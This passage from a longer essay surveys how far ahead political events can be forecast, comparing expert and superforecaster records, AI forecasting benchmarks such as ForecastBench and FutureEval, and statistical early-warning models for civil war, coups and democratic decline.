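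In a comment on the study, the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are moderately regular. If they are very regular, generalists can see them too, and if they are irregular, nobody can. Building nuclear weapons has a fairly short list of requirements, while borders change for many unrelated reasons. Treisman added that it is sometimes easier to predict further ahead. In his own research, this was true of the effect of economic development on whether countries become democracies.

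Tetlock and colleagues think four questions might reproduce most of what the specialists knew: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or economic help could make it stop. The risk is high when the answer to the first two is yes and the answer to the last two is no. If this is right, the specialists' advantage came from knowing what to ask, and a rival can use the same questions once someone writes them down. But nobody has such a list for border changes or coups. A superhuman planner that found one would have an advantage for as long as it kept it secret.

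Some of the remaining error was avoidable. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula requires, though the nuclear specialists came closest to it. Forecasters also erred in different directions, and averaging their forecasts cancels out such errors. The group's average beat most of its members, and averaging helped most at 25 years. A machine would get the arithmetic right and could average thousands of its own attempts, so it should do somewhat better than these experts even with no new insight into politics.

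Another commentator, Paul Poast, raised a problem that matters more to a planner than these scores do. A government told that Iran has a 30% chance of going nuclear would rather know how much that chance would change if the government eased sanctions or threatened to attack. That requires a causal forecast, which estimates the probability of an event if someone deliberately makes a given change. The experts of 1988 and 1997 forecast what they expected to happen, so their scores don't show whether they could have predicted the effects of an intervention.

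### How elections come into view

The prime minister cares more about votes than about other countries' borders, and forecasters have far more cases to learn from when predicting votes. In a 2016 study, the political scientists Will Jennings and Christopher Wlezien compared over 26,000 opinion polls from 45 countries with the results of the elections that followed. Early polls gave some information about the result, and polls became more informative as the vote approached. Voters' preferences took shape earlier in parliamentary systems than in presidential ones, where voters may know little about the candidates at first. Jennings and Wlezien later found that polls in the last week before an election missed a party's vote share by about two percentage points on average.

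Suppose, for example, that the prime minister's party leads by four points. If polls taken a year ahead typically miss the final margin by eight points, the party has about a 69% chance of finishing first. If it has the same lead on the eve of the vote, when polls typically miss by three points, the chance is 91%, because there is less time left for something to upset the lead.

In a 2017 study in *Science*, Ryan Kennedy, Stefan Wojcik and David Lazer tested forecasts of direct elections for president or other chief executive. They used data from more than 500 elections in 86 countries, plus polls from 146 rounds of voting. Their models correctly predicted the winner in 80 to 90% of the elections they had not used to build them. Political institutions and incumbency helped to predict the result, while the state of the economy helped surprisingly little. An incumbent can therefore often get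 a good forecast of whether he will win the next election. But where incumbents nearly always win, a model that is right nine times in ten may add little to the base rate.

Muehlhauser thinks forecasters probably can't beat chance on which party will hold the majority two elections from now, because control changes hands regularly in established democracies, but this is his judgement rather than a measured result. Some patterns do allow longer-range forecasts. In the United States, the president's party lost seats in the House of Representatives in 18 of the 20 midterm elections from 1946 to 2022, so a forecaster can expect a loss at a midterm six years away without knowing who will be president. The pattern is much less useful for predicting the size of the loss or who will hold the majority afterwards.

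This makes it reasonable to plan around the next election, but not the one after it. It also gives incumbents early warning, since a prime minister who learns a year ahead that he will probably lose can use that year to win voters back or change the rules.

### Horizons at which forecasters have shown skill

How far ahead people can forecast depends on the event and on the benchmark they have to beat. Giving every outcome equal odds is an easier benchmark to beat than using base rates, so the table names the benchmark in each case. A short horizon may only mean that nobody has tested a longer one.

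| Event | Longest horizon with demonstrated skill | Comparison and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World events on questions lasting months | About 1 year | Superforecasters beat guessing; ordinary forecasters did not at that distance |
| Party control, policy and economic growth | 3–5 years, weakly | Experts in Tetlock's first study barely beat equal odds, and did not clearly beat simple extrapolation |
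| Next national election | Months, and more weakly from early in the cycle | Polls compared with results by Jennings and Wlezien |
| Majority party two elections ahead | None shown | Muehlhauser's judgement; no direct test |
| Changes of borders | 25 years, weakly by the end | Tetlock and colleagues: small gain over the base rate, with no advantage for specialists |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 25 years | Tetlock and colleagues: specialists halved the base-rate error, but only three countries changed status |
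| Use of nuclear weapons in war | Unknown | No case since 1945 against which to score forecasts |

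## Do AI systems forecast politics better than the best humans?

Superforecasters are the best human forecasters on political questions up to about a year ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people on such questions. AI systems were clearly worse than superforecasters at the time, but the best systems had roughly matched them by the end of 2026, so the prediction is only now being seriously tested.

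### How ForecastBench works

The easiest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask it about past events that its training data doesn't cover. Such tests are unreliable, because news of the outcome can leak in through a search result or a later round of training. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of research by the forecasting website Metaculus, casts doubt on most early claims that AI had matched superforecasters. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet.

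*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A program generates dataset questions by filling in templates from public statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The overall score weights the two kinds equally.

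The human score dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on a set of 200 questions. Each answered 20 of the questions alone, then saw and discussed the others' forecasts. On questions up to six months ahead, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Two years later the superforecasters still had the best overall score, but their lead over the top AI system, from Cassi AI, was very small. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It scored higher than the superforecasters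 on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI had probably caught up with the superforecasters, since the margins of error overlap too much to show who is ahead.

### An old human score and a visible price

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human score that is two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters of 2024 and today's systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on adjusting correctly for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's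 data, found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell by 4.7 points out of 100 in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Newer questions were harder, and the scoring scale had shifted.

Good Judgment also complained in an earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that the superforecasters didn't work in teams. This is only partly right, since they could discuss the questions in the second half of the exercise. But only about eight people answered each question on average, whereas Good Judgment typically assigns at least 16 and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives.

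The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment expects that a single new round would also soon be out of date.

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on market questions, so an AI system can do fairly well by repeating it. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Dominus compared 527 entrants with the prices they had seen and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly did better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the price. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

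The superforecasters also saw the market price, so the price doesn't explain how Cassi caught up with them. But when forecasters can see the price, market questions measure how far they can improve on a crowd's opinion, and a planner often has no crowd to consult. For example, there is no prediction market on whether a particular general would obey an order to close parliament. ForecastBench also tests plain models that can't search for news. Without the price, their typical score on market questions was 51.5, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With the price, it was 68.1, still lower than if they had copied the price.

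### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions. A team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on Metaculus, competes against a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question and could talk to one another. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

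The bot team's score on a question is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), where each probability is the one that team gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better. The table shows the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The third column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 60%.

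| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if professionals gave 60% | Clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% | Professionals |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% | None |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% | Professionals |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% | Professionals |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% | None |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% | None |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error for the spring gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins (Wilson, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, 2026). The best individual forecasters were still human. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four.

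An AI system has also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition with about fifty questions, such as who would win Nepal's election and whether the United States would attack Iran. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first win by an AI.

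One win is weak evidence that AI is better. Only two of the people and two of the AI systems in the spring top ten were also in it partway through the summer, so luck plays a large part. The more bots enter, the more likely one of them is to get lucky. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted that bots held five of the top ten places in August but compared such results to exhibition matches. He works with Preseen, and a year earlier he wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best people on political questions.

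### Politics alone, and further ahead

None of these contests tests political forecasting alone. ForecastBench mixes questions about protests in Niger with questions about share prices, and FutureEval mixes elections with Tesla's car deliveries. Metaculus did split the spring results by type of answer, and the bots scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and +3.5 on numerical ones, though the samples were small. If that difference is real, the overall average overstates how well AI does on the kind of question a strategist is most likely to ask, such as whether a court will annul a decree.

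The clearest recent result for politics alone compares superforecasters with a prediction market, not with an AI system. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covers forecasts for 16 races on the day before the American midterm elections. The superforecasters did better, with a Brier score of 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. But 16 races is a small sample, and the results aren't independent. The superforecasters gave Democrats better odds than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all three, so one correct judgement about the national mood could explain much of the lead. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents both expert and AI forecasts about American democracy, which should allow a more direct comparison as the outcomes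 become known.

Evidence about longer horizons is even scarcer. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved within about five months. ForecastBench collects forecasts for up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment pointed out in April 2026 that most of the questions with known answers had short horizons. The superforecasters' first three-year forecasts come due in July 2027, and their ten-year forecasts in 2034. Until then, any evidence that AI matches the best human forecasters applies only to horizons of months. Nobody knows whether AI can match the specialists who forecast the spread of nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, or whether it could help the prime minister with forecasts for year five.

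### A limit or a pause?

Parity between AI and human forecasters is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are near the limit, but it would also occur for a while if AI were on its way to surpassing people. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, proposes watching whether AI improves further. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right if it levels off at the human level, but they are wrong if it keeps improving. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

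Levelling off in forecasting scores would be evidence of a limit only if the underlying models kept getting better at other things. According to Metaculus's summary, better models have recently added about 0.9 points a month on its scale. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, each pair using two versions of the same model, and the version that reasoned for longer won every time. So these simple bots had not levelled off, but they were weaker than the best ones. The best team's gain of one point between spring and summer could easily be chance, because the spring margin of error was 3.6 points either way with 99 questions. Reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions.

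Comparing AI with human forecasters can also hide AI's progress, because the humans use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. If professionals adopt the bots' best ideas, the gap will stay near zero while both sides improve. Narayanan and Kapoor allow their human teams "simple automated tools", but a frontier model hardly counts as a simple tool. A fairer test would include a group of forecasters who work without AI.

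One report, from a little-known group, suggests that AI forecasting has levelled off. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) looked at 25 rounds of ForecastBench between 2024 and 2026. It found that leading models added almost nothing to what the market price already showed, and that newer models did no better. In the one round with human data, superforecasters added roughly ten times as much as the models. If the result is right, the models were well short of what was possible and were not improving.

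If the best systems had reached the limit of what can be predicted from the same information, they would also agree with one another and make the same errors, because the best possible forecast from given information is a single number. When good systems disagree, averaging their forecasts can remove some of the error. If one says 60% and another says 80%, the Brier score of their average, 70%, is 0.01 better than the mean of their two scores, whatever the outcome. In general, the gain is a quarter of the squared difference between the two forecasts. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The difference is within the noise, but it suggests that the leading bots were still making different, avoidable mistakes.

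However, agreement between forecasts would prove little on its own. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. All three may be close to the best possible forecast, or they may all be based on the same evidence and contain the same mistake.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a shared mistake of this kind. The best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one within months. Errors that keep going in the same direction can be reduced, because a forecaster who notices the pattern can correct for it. Convergence would be good evidence of a limit only if the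 systems used different models and sources and their remaining errors had no pattern that anyone could exploit.

In August 2026, AI forecasters had not reached the limit of how well politics can be forecast. De Neufville notes that they still can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and can be overconfident. If systems with these faults already match the best people, the best people are probably not at the limit either. That is a reason to expect AI to pull ahead, though perhaps not by much. Narayanan and Kapoor worded their prediction so loosely that a small lead might not settle whether they were right.

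### Forecasts for someone who has to choose

A system could beat every superforecaster on ordinary questions and still be a poor adviser. For example, a prime minister deciding whether to put a loyal general in command needs a causal forecast of how the appointment would change the risk of a coup, and a conditional forecast may mislead him.

Suppose the army is equally likely to be restless or calm, and outsiders can't tell which. Suppose also that prime ministers appoint a loyal general 80% of the time when the army is restless and 20% of the time when it is calm.

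| | Risk of a coup with the loyal general | Risk without him |
|---|---|---|
| Restless army | 20% | 30% |
| Calm army | 2% | 4% |
| **Conditional forecast** | **16.4%** | **9.2%** |
| **Causal forecast** | **11%** | **17%** |

Appointing the general lowers the risk whether the army is restless or calm. But an outsider who hears about the appointment should conclude that the army is probably restless, so the correct conditional forecast of the risk is higher if the general is appointed than if he isn't. If the prime minister took the conditional forecasts as advice, he would not appoint the general and would run a 17% risk instead of 11%.

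Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement. These experts were working on a benchmark to measure the difference.

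The first ForecastBench results had already shown a related weakness. Karger and colleagues asked models how likely it was that two events would both happen, or that one would happen without the other. A conditional probability is the chance of both events divided by the chance of the condition, so a system that misjudges the chance of both events will usually misjudge the conditional probability too. On a set of questions that included these combinations, the best model of 2024 had a Brier score of 0.130. The superforecasters hadn't answered the combined questions, but multiplying their separate forecasts, as if the events were unrelated, gave a better score of 0.076. That probably understates their skill, since they could have allowed for links between events, such as a recession making a stock-market record less likely.

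An adviser can turn conditional forecasts into a causal one by making them separately for each relevant circumstance. In the coup example, it would forecast the effect of the appointment on a restless army and on a calm one, then average the two with equal weight. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, but an AI system just needs more computing time. Alexander says that at least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method requires the adviser to think of every circumstance that affects both the decision and the outcome. If prime ministers tend to act on secret warnings that the adviser has left out, its answer will still be wrong.

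### Replaying history in a game

Nobody can directly score a causal forecast in real politics, because if a prime minister appoints a general, we never see what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build cities and armies and compete for territory. Researchers can save a game and play on from the same position many times, then change only one thing and play it many times again. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also uses simulated worlds for forecasting.

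Suppose a player's capital falls in 170 of 1,000 replays, but in only 110 of 1,000 when the researchers give that player one more army. The extra army lowers the risk by about six percentage points, with a margin of error of about three. The researchers can compare this effect with the one an AI system predicted. They can also test the system's conditional forecasts against games in which the player chose to build the army, perhaps because an enemy was approaching.

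Replays could also measure irreducible error, which nobody has managed to do for real politics. If the capital falls in 17% of replays from a given position, a forecaster who knows only that position can't expect a Brier score better than 0.141. Repeating this for events 10, 50 and 100 turns ahead would show where the prediction horizon lies in the game and how close people and machines come to the best possible forecast within that horizon.

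Freeciv is much simpler than politics, but Alexander sees no obvious reason why the differences between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting should not be similar in both. Reflexivity is one reason to doubt this, because a system could learn to judge the effect of an extra army in Freeciv very accurately without learning to predict how other officers will react to the appointment of a loyal general.

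## How well do statistical models warn of civil war, coups and instability?

Early-warning models use statistics to compare many countries that once faced similar conditions, because researchers cannot replay a real country's history as they can a game of Freeciv. The models estimate from past cases how often facts about a country, such as its form of government and recent deaths in fighting, came before a crisis. They then give every country a risk score for some period ahead or, in newer systems, forecast how many people will die. Researchers test the models on years they left out when building them. The models cover every country in every period, so their record includes crises that the organisers of a forecasting tournament might not have thought to ask about.

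### Four facts about a country

The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of American researchers whose work the CIA funds. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) counted 141 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003. These included civil wars, mass killings by governments and "adverse regime changes", which were mostly sudden shifts from democracy towards autocracy. The researchers had data on about 7,500 country-years (each is one country observed for one year), so an outbreak began in about 1.9% of them.

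For each of 117 outbreaks with usable data, the researchers picked three countries in the same region that had stayed stable at the time, and compared all four countries as they had been two years before the outbreak. After trying many variables, they kept four: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated severely against a minority. With these four variables, they correctly classified just over 80% of both the outbreaks and the stable cases.

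The type of regime mattered most. The table compares each type's odds of trouble two years later with those of a full autocracy. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Type of regime | Odds of any instability | Odds of adverse regime change |
|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | 1 | 1 |
| Partial autocracy | 6 | 17 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6 | 13 |
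| Partial democracy with factionalism | 37 | 157 |
| Full democracy | 3 | 4 |

Factionalism here means a polarised, winner-take-all struggle between rival blocs. The figure of 157 is very rough, with a margin of error from 21 to 1,164. The figures for full democracies could be due to chance. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the data include some low-level violence as a sign of factionalism, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence, the effect of regime type hardly changed.

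The researchers had expected to need a complicated model. But ethnic diversity, inequality, oil exports and inflation added nothing useful, and neural networks did not do substantially better than simple regression. The neural networks used the same kind of yearly statistics as the regression, so their result may reflect the limits of those statistics more than the limits of politics, though it appears to support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that cleverer methods gain little in politics.

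### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a crisis begins in 2% of country-years, and a model catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the other country-years. In 1,000 country-years there will be 20 crises. The model catches 16 of them and raises 98 false alarms, so only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, are right.

The Task Force's model had an even lower share in its most realistic test. Goldstone and colleagues tested how well an analyst would have done with the model from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they set the model's weights using only outbreaks from before that year, ranked every eligible country by risk two years ahead, and treated the riskiest fifth as alarms.

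| | Crisis began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| All other countries | 3 | 992 |

A crisis followed only 7% of the alarms, but that was about 24 times the rate for countries without an alarm (0.3%).

Predicting that every country would stay stable would have been right 98% of the time, compared with 81% for the model, but would have missed every crisis. The Brier score is a fairer measure. Forecasting the base rate of 1.7% for every country would have scored 0.0166, while forecasting 7.2% for the flagged countries and 0.3% for the rest would have scored 0.0158. The model therefore had real skill, but sorting countries into these two groups removed only about 5% of the error.

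The model looks much more powerful in the matched samples that the researchers used to build it, where a crisis followed in 87% of cases in the top tenth of risk scores. But outbreaks made up a quarter of those samples, compared with only about 2% of real country-years. In the 1995–2004 test, the top tenth contained 14 outbreaks in roughly 125 country-years, or about 11%.

Goldstone and colleagues also tried other lead times. The model was slightly more accurate with data from one year before an outbreak, and still 75% accurate with data from four years before. If crises begin in 1.7% of country-years, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% reduces the share of alarms that are right from 6.5% to 4.9%. Accuracy falls slowly because the inputs change slowly. A polarised partial democracy with high infant mortality will often still fit that description four years later. The prediction horizon for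 identifying the countries most at risk is therefore longer than four years. But because the inputs change so little, the model is not much help in predicting which of those four years is the most dangerous.

In a presentation on conflict forecasting, political scientist Philip Schrodt's firm, Parus Analytics, gives the Task Force's two-year forecasts an AUC of roughly 0.8 and describes superforecasters as similarly accurate. AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases by risk, so it can be high even if nearly all of the model's alarms are false.

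### Forecasting deaths month by month

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, is designed to be more exact about time and place. The team trains a separate model for each month from one to 36 months ahead (Hegre 2020). The six-month model, for example, learns only what tends to happen six months after a given situation. ViEWS makes forecasts for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 kilometres wide.

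Most of these forecasts are easy. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of monthly country records show no deaths, as do 99% of those for grid squares. A model can therefore look accurate by predicting that places at peace or at war will stay that way. To test how well researchers could predict changes, the ViEWS team held a competition to forecast the rise or fall in deaths for each month from October 2020 to March 2021, using data up to August 2020.

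Every country-level entry beat the organisers' benchmark model. But on a score designed for the contest, which adds a penalty for predicting the wrong direction of change, none beat a rule that always predicted no change. Hegre and colleagues report that most entries also did worse than this rule on common measures of accuracy, and that even sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

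The choice of score explains part of this defeat. Suppose a country has a 60% chance of no change and a 40% chance of 100 more deaths. A forecast of no change is wrong by 40 deaths on average, while a forecast of 40 more deaths, the average of the possible outcomes, is wrong by 48. Squaring the errors before averaging them reverses the ranking, with 4,000 for the first forecast and 2,400 for the second. The contest's special score used the size of the errors without squaring them, and *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) reports that the no-change rule had the best average on that score.

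Forecasts generally got worse the further ahead they went, as in a test on the years 2017 to 2019. Results in the live contest were more erratic because a few wars dominated them, above all the one in Ethiopia's Tigray region. By the seventh month, five of the nine country-level entries could each have been dropped without making the combined forecast worse. In a summary of the results for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) concluded that there is some predictable signal over a period of months, but probably also a limit to how well models can do.

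Forecasters in the second competition gave probabilities for different death tolls instead of a single number. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths have the same average but call for very different preparations. The main score, where lower is better, works like a Brier score for quantities. For every possible toll, it takes the gap between the forecast probability that deaths would be no higher than that and the outcome, which counts as 1 if they were no higher and 0 otherwise. It then adds up the squares of these gaps. A forecast that gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 scores about 1 if nobody dies and about 82 if 101 people do.

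The organisers published the scores of several simple rules for entrants to beat. Each forecast covers a calendar year and uses data up to the previous October.

| Year | No deaths anywhere | October's deaths repeat | Same spread as the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| 2019 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 2020 | 32 | 24 | 21 |
| 2021 | 87 | 86 | 77 |
| 2022 | 121 | 131 | 124 |
| 2023 | 54 | 679 | 50 |

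From 2018 to 2020, the rule of predicting that each country's past year would repeat itself had an error between a third and 60% lower than predicting no deaths anywhere. In 2021 its error was only 12% lower. In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and the war in Ethiopia grew much deadlier, the rule did slightly worse than predicting no deaths. Its score of 679 for 2023 probably reflects the end of the war in Tigray, because the rule projected the killing of October 2022 forward and the two sides signed a truce in November. Recent history is a good guide to a war that continues, but it gives no warning that a war is about to start or stop.

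### New wars in peaceful countries

Countries that have recently had a war often relapse, so a forecaster can get many cases right just by checking which countries have been at war. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) focuses on the outbreaks this check misses. The "hard problem" is to foresee conflict in a country that has been peaceful, where the baseline risk is always low.

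Suppose a model catches 80% of outbreaks and wrongly flags 10% of quiet cases, both in countries just out of a war and in countries with a long peace. If the base rate is 20% in the postwar countries, two-thirds of the alarms there will be right. If it is 0.5% in the long-peaceful countries, only one alarm in 26 will be right. The model is equally good at telling dangerous cases from safe ones in both groups, but a smaller share of its alarms are right in the second group because outbreaks are much rarer there.

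Mueller and Rauh try to improve predictions by using news. Their program sorts the words in more than four million newspaper articles into topics. A second program, which combines many decision trees, then estimates the risk of conflict from how much coverage each topic receives. Their earlier article, *Reading Between the Lines*, found that changes in a country's news topics help to predict when conflict will start. It compared each country with its own past, because a model that compares countries with one another mostly identifies which ones have had wars before. If stories about trade and court cases give way to stories about the army, the risk score can rise even in a country that has never had a civil war.

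News adds useful information, but the low base rate limits how much it helps. If news halved the false alarms in the example, from 10% of quiet cases to 5%, about 7% of alarms in peaceful countries would be right instead of 4%. The method also depends on journalists noticing trouble and being free to report it. If a friend of the prime minister buys the largest broadcaster, coverage may become calmer while the danger grows.

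### Coups and the loss of democracy

The prime minister is more interested in coups and the end of democracy than in civil war. The Task Force's model did best on adverse regime changes, correctly classifying about 88% of both the outbreaks and the stable cases. But these changes are rarer than instability in general, so the higher accuracy does not make the model's alarms more reliable. If they begin in 1% of country-years, about 7% of the alarms from a model with that accuracy would be correct.

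The model also misses slow declines. Most of the adverse regime changes were falls of at least six points within three years on a 21-point scale of democracy. If the prime minister lowered his country's score by one point a year for ten years, he could destroy its democracy without ever producing such a fall. The Varieties of Democracy project, a group based in Sweden that rates political systems, has since estimated the risk that a country will drop at least one step within two years on a four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. This method catches some gradual declines, but only in the year when a country drops from one step to the next.

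A coup in which one dictator replaces another usually isn't an adverse regime change, so coups need their own models. In a 1990 study of 121 countries, John Londregan and Keith Poole found that poverty makes coups more likely and that each coup raises the risk of another. In 2014 Andreas Beger, Cassy Dorff and Michael Ward combined several models to forecast "irregular leadership changes" over six months. These include coups as well as rebellions and protests that force a leader out.

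The base-rate problem is extreme when coup models are used to predict the month of a coup. Suppose a model correctly puts a president's risk at 1.5% a month. His risk over a year is about 17%, which is high enough to justify worrying about his generals. But in any particular month the best forecast is that no coup will happen, and if he cancelled his foreign trips for a year, the precaution would probably prove unnecessary. Whether officers act depends largely on what they expect one another to do, and very little about those expectations can be inferred from poverty rates and past coups.

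### Will better data keep raising accuracy?

Cederman and Weidmann (2017), in *Predicting armed conflict*, argued that expectations for forecasting war should be modest. Wars are rare, involve many actors, and have different causes in different periods, so past cases are a weaker guide than they are for elections. Much of the data comes from news reports, which are patchy where violence is worst. Cederman and Weidmann doubted that larger datasets and more powerful algorithms could make up for these problems without a good theory of why people fight. They thought the most promising forecasts were short-term ones of where violence will occur within an ongoing conflict.

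Defenders of forecasting cite its results. Ward (2013) presented a model that made monthly forecasts up to six months ahead and was about as accurate on new data as on the data used to build it. Hegre, Metternich and colleagues (2017), in *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting*, welcomed the debate and pointed to the growing supply of data and computing power. The longest check is *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which compares forecasts made in 2011 with nine years of events. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, especially for major wars, but they missed some important shifts between regions.

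Recent machine-learning work also shows progress, mostly of the kind that Cederman and Weidmann expected. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) argues that variables chosen by hand may capture only a fraction of the information in past violence, and uses a neural network that learns patterns in space and time on its own. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes ShapeFinder, which forecasts by matching recent patterns of violence to similar ones in the past. For the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, and ShapeFinder predicted this for eight. It happened in seven squares in total. This is one example from an area that was already violent, and the totals don't show whether ShapeFinder chose the right squares.

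These improvements could still be useful in many places, since 77 countries had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). But the improvements don't show that anyone has become much better at predicting the next war in a peaceful country.

*The Future is a Moving Target* tested the Task Force's model on other periods and found that its predictive power varied substantially over time. It was highest from 1995 to 2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used for their realistic test, so the model's published record was better than its users should have expected in other decades. This result fits Cederman and Weidmann's warning about changing causes. A model with better data could adapt, as their opponents can argue, but it would first need enough new crises to learn from, and only a few begin each year.

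### What a 7% alarm is worth

The usefulness of a forecast with so many false alarms depends on what someone does with it. Mueller and Rauh therefore ask how many interventions a decision-maker should pay for at a given level of risk. Suppose a civil war would cost a country $100 billion, and a $1 billion aid programme would reduce the chance of war by a quarter. The programme is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 4%. An alarm that is right 7% of the time is above that threshold, although the money will usually go to a country that would have stayed at peace anyway.

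A foreign government seeking to profit from other countries' crises could also use such alarms. From 1995 to 2004, the Task Force's model would have flagged about 25 countries a year. A government with agents and money in all of them would have been present for 18 of the 21 crises, without knowing when any crisis would start. The prime minister can't spread his resources across countries, because he governs only one. If he learns that it is in the riskiest fifth, he knows that trouble is more likely than usual, but still unlikely in any given year. He doesn't know whether it would start with a strike, a general or a disputed election.

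The prime minister could also misread the model as advice. Goldstone and colleagues compared countries that already had different kinds of regime. They didn't measure what happens when a leader tries to turn one kind into another, and the full autocracies in their data are those whose rulers had already succeeded. So if his country is a partial democracy with factions, the much lower odds of instability for full autocracies in the table don't show that he would be safer trying to create one. He would have to bring about an adverse regime change himself, and the model doesn't estimate whether he would survive it.

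## What do surprise attacks and failed intelligence warnings show?

Early-warning models work mostly from public statistics, which can't reveal a secret decision to attack. Intelligence services try to discover such decisions, but their best-known cases are failures. After almost every surprise attack, investigators find that the victim already had information pointing to it. If a better analyst could have predicted the attack from that information, people were well short of the limit of prediction, and a superhuman planner could do better. If the information looks clear only in hindsight, the failures support the ceiling argument.

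### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

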